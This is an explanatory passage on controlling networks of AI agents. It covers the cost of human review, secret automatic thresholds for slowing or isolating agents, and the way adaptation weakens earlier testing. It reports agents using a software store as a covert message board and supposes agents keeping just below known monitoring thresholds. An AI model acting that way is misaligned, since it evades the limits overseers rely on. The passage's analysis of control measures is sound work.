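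Human reviewers may not keep up with a network's output. If a network proposed 10,000 payments a day and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days. Insulation can also fail through a channel that nobody considered, such as the software store that the OpenAI agents used as a message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

Automatic limits could act faster than people. Tomašev and colleagues suggest slowing or isolating agents that acquire too much computing power, create new agents too quickly or improve suddenly on tests. Agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold, so the exact triggers would have to remain secret. Whoever controlled the limits would have a great deal of power, and an attacker who gained control could switch them off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that developers have yet to work out many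 of these measures in practice.

Limits are easiest to enforce when a network only has to cover a known set of tasks. Its developers can fix the agents, links and message formats, then test the complete system on those tasks. A network that adapts has to change some of these components, and each change makes earlier tests a less reliable guide to what the network can do. Developers can require approval and new tests before a change takes effect, but the more often they do so, the more slowly the network can learn.
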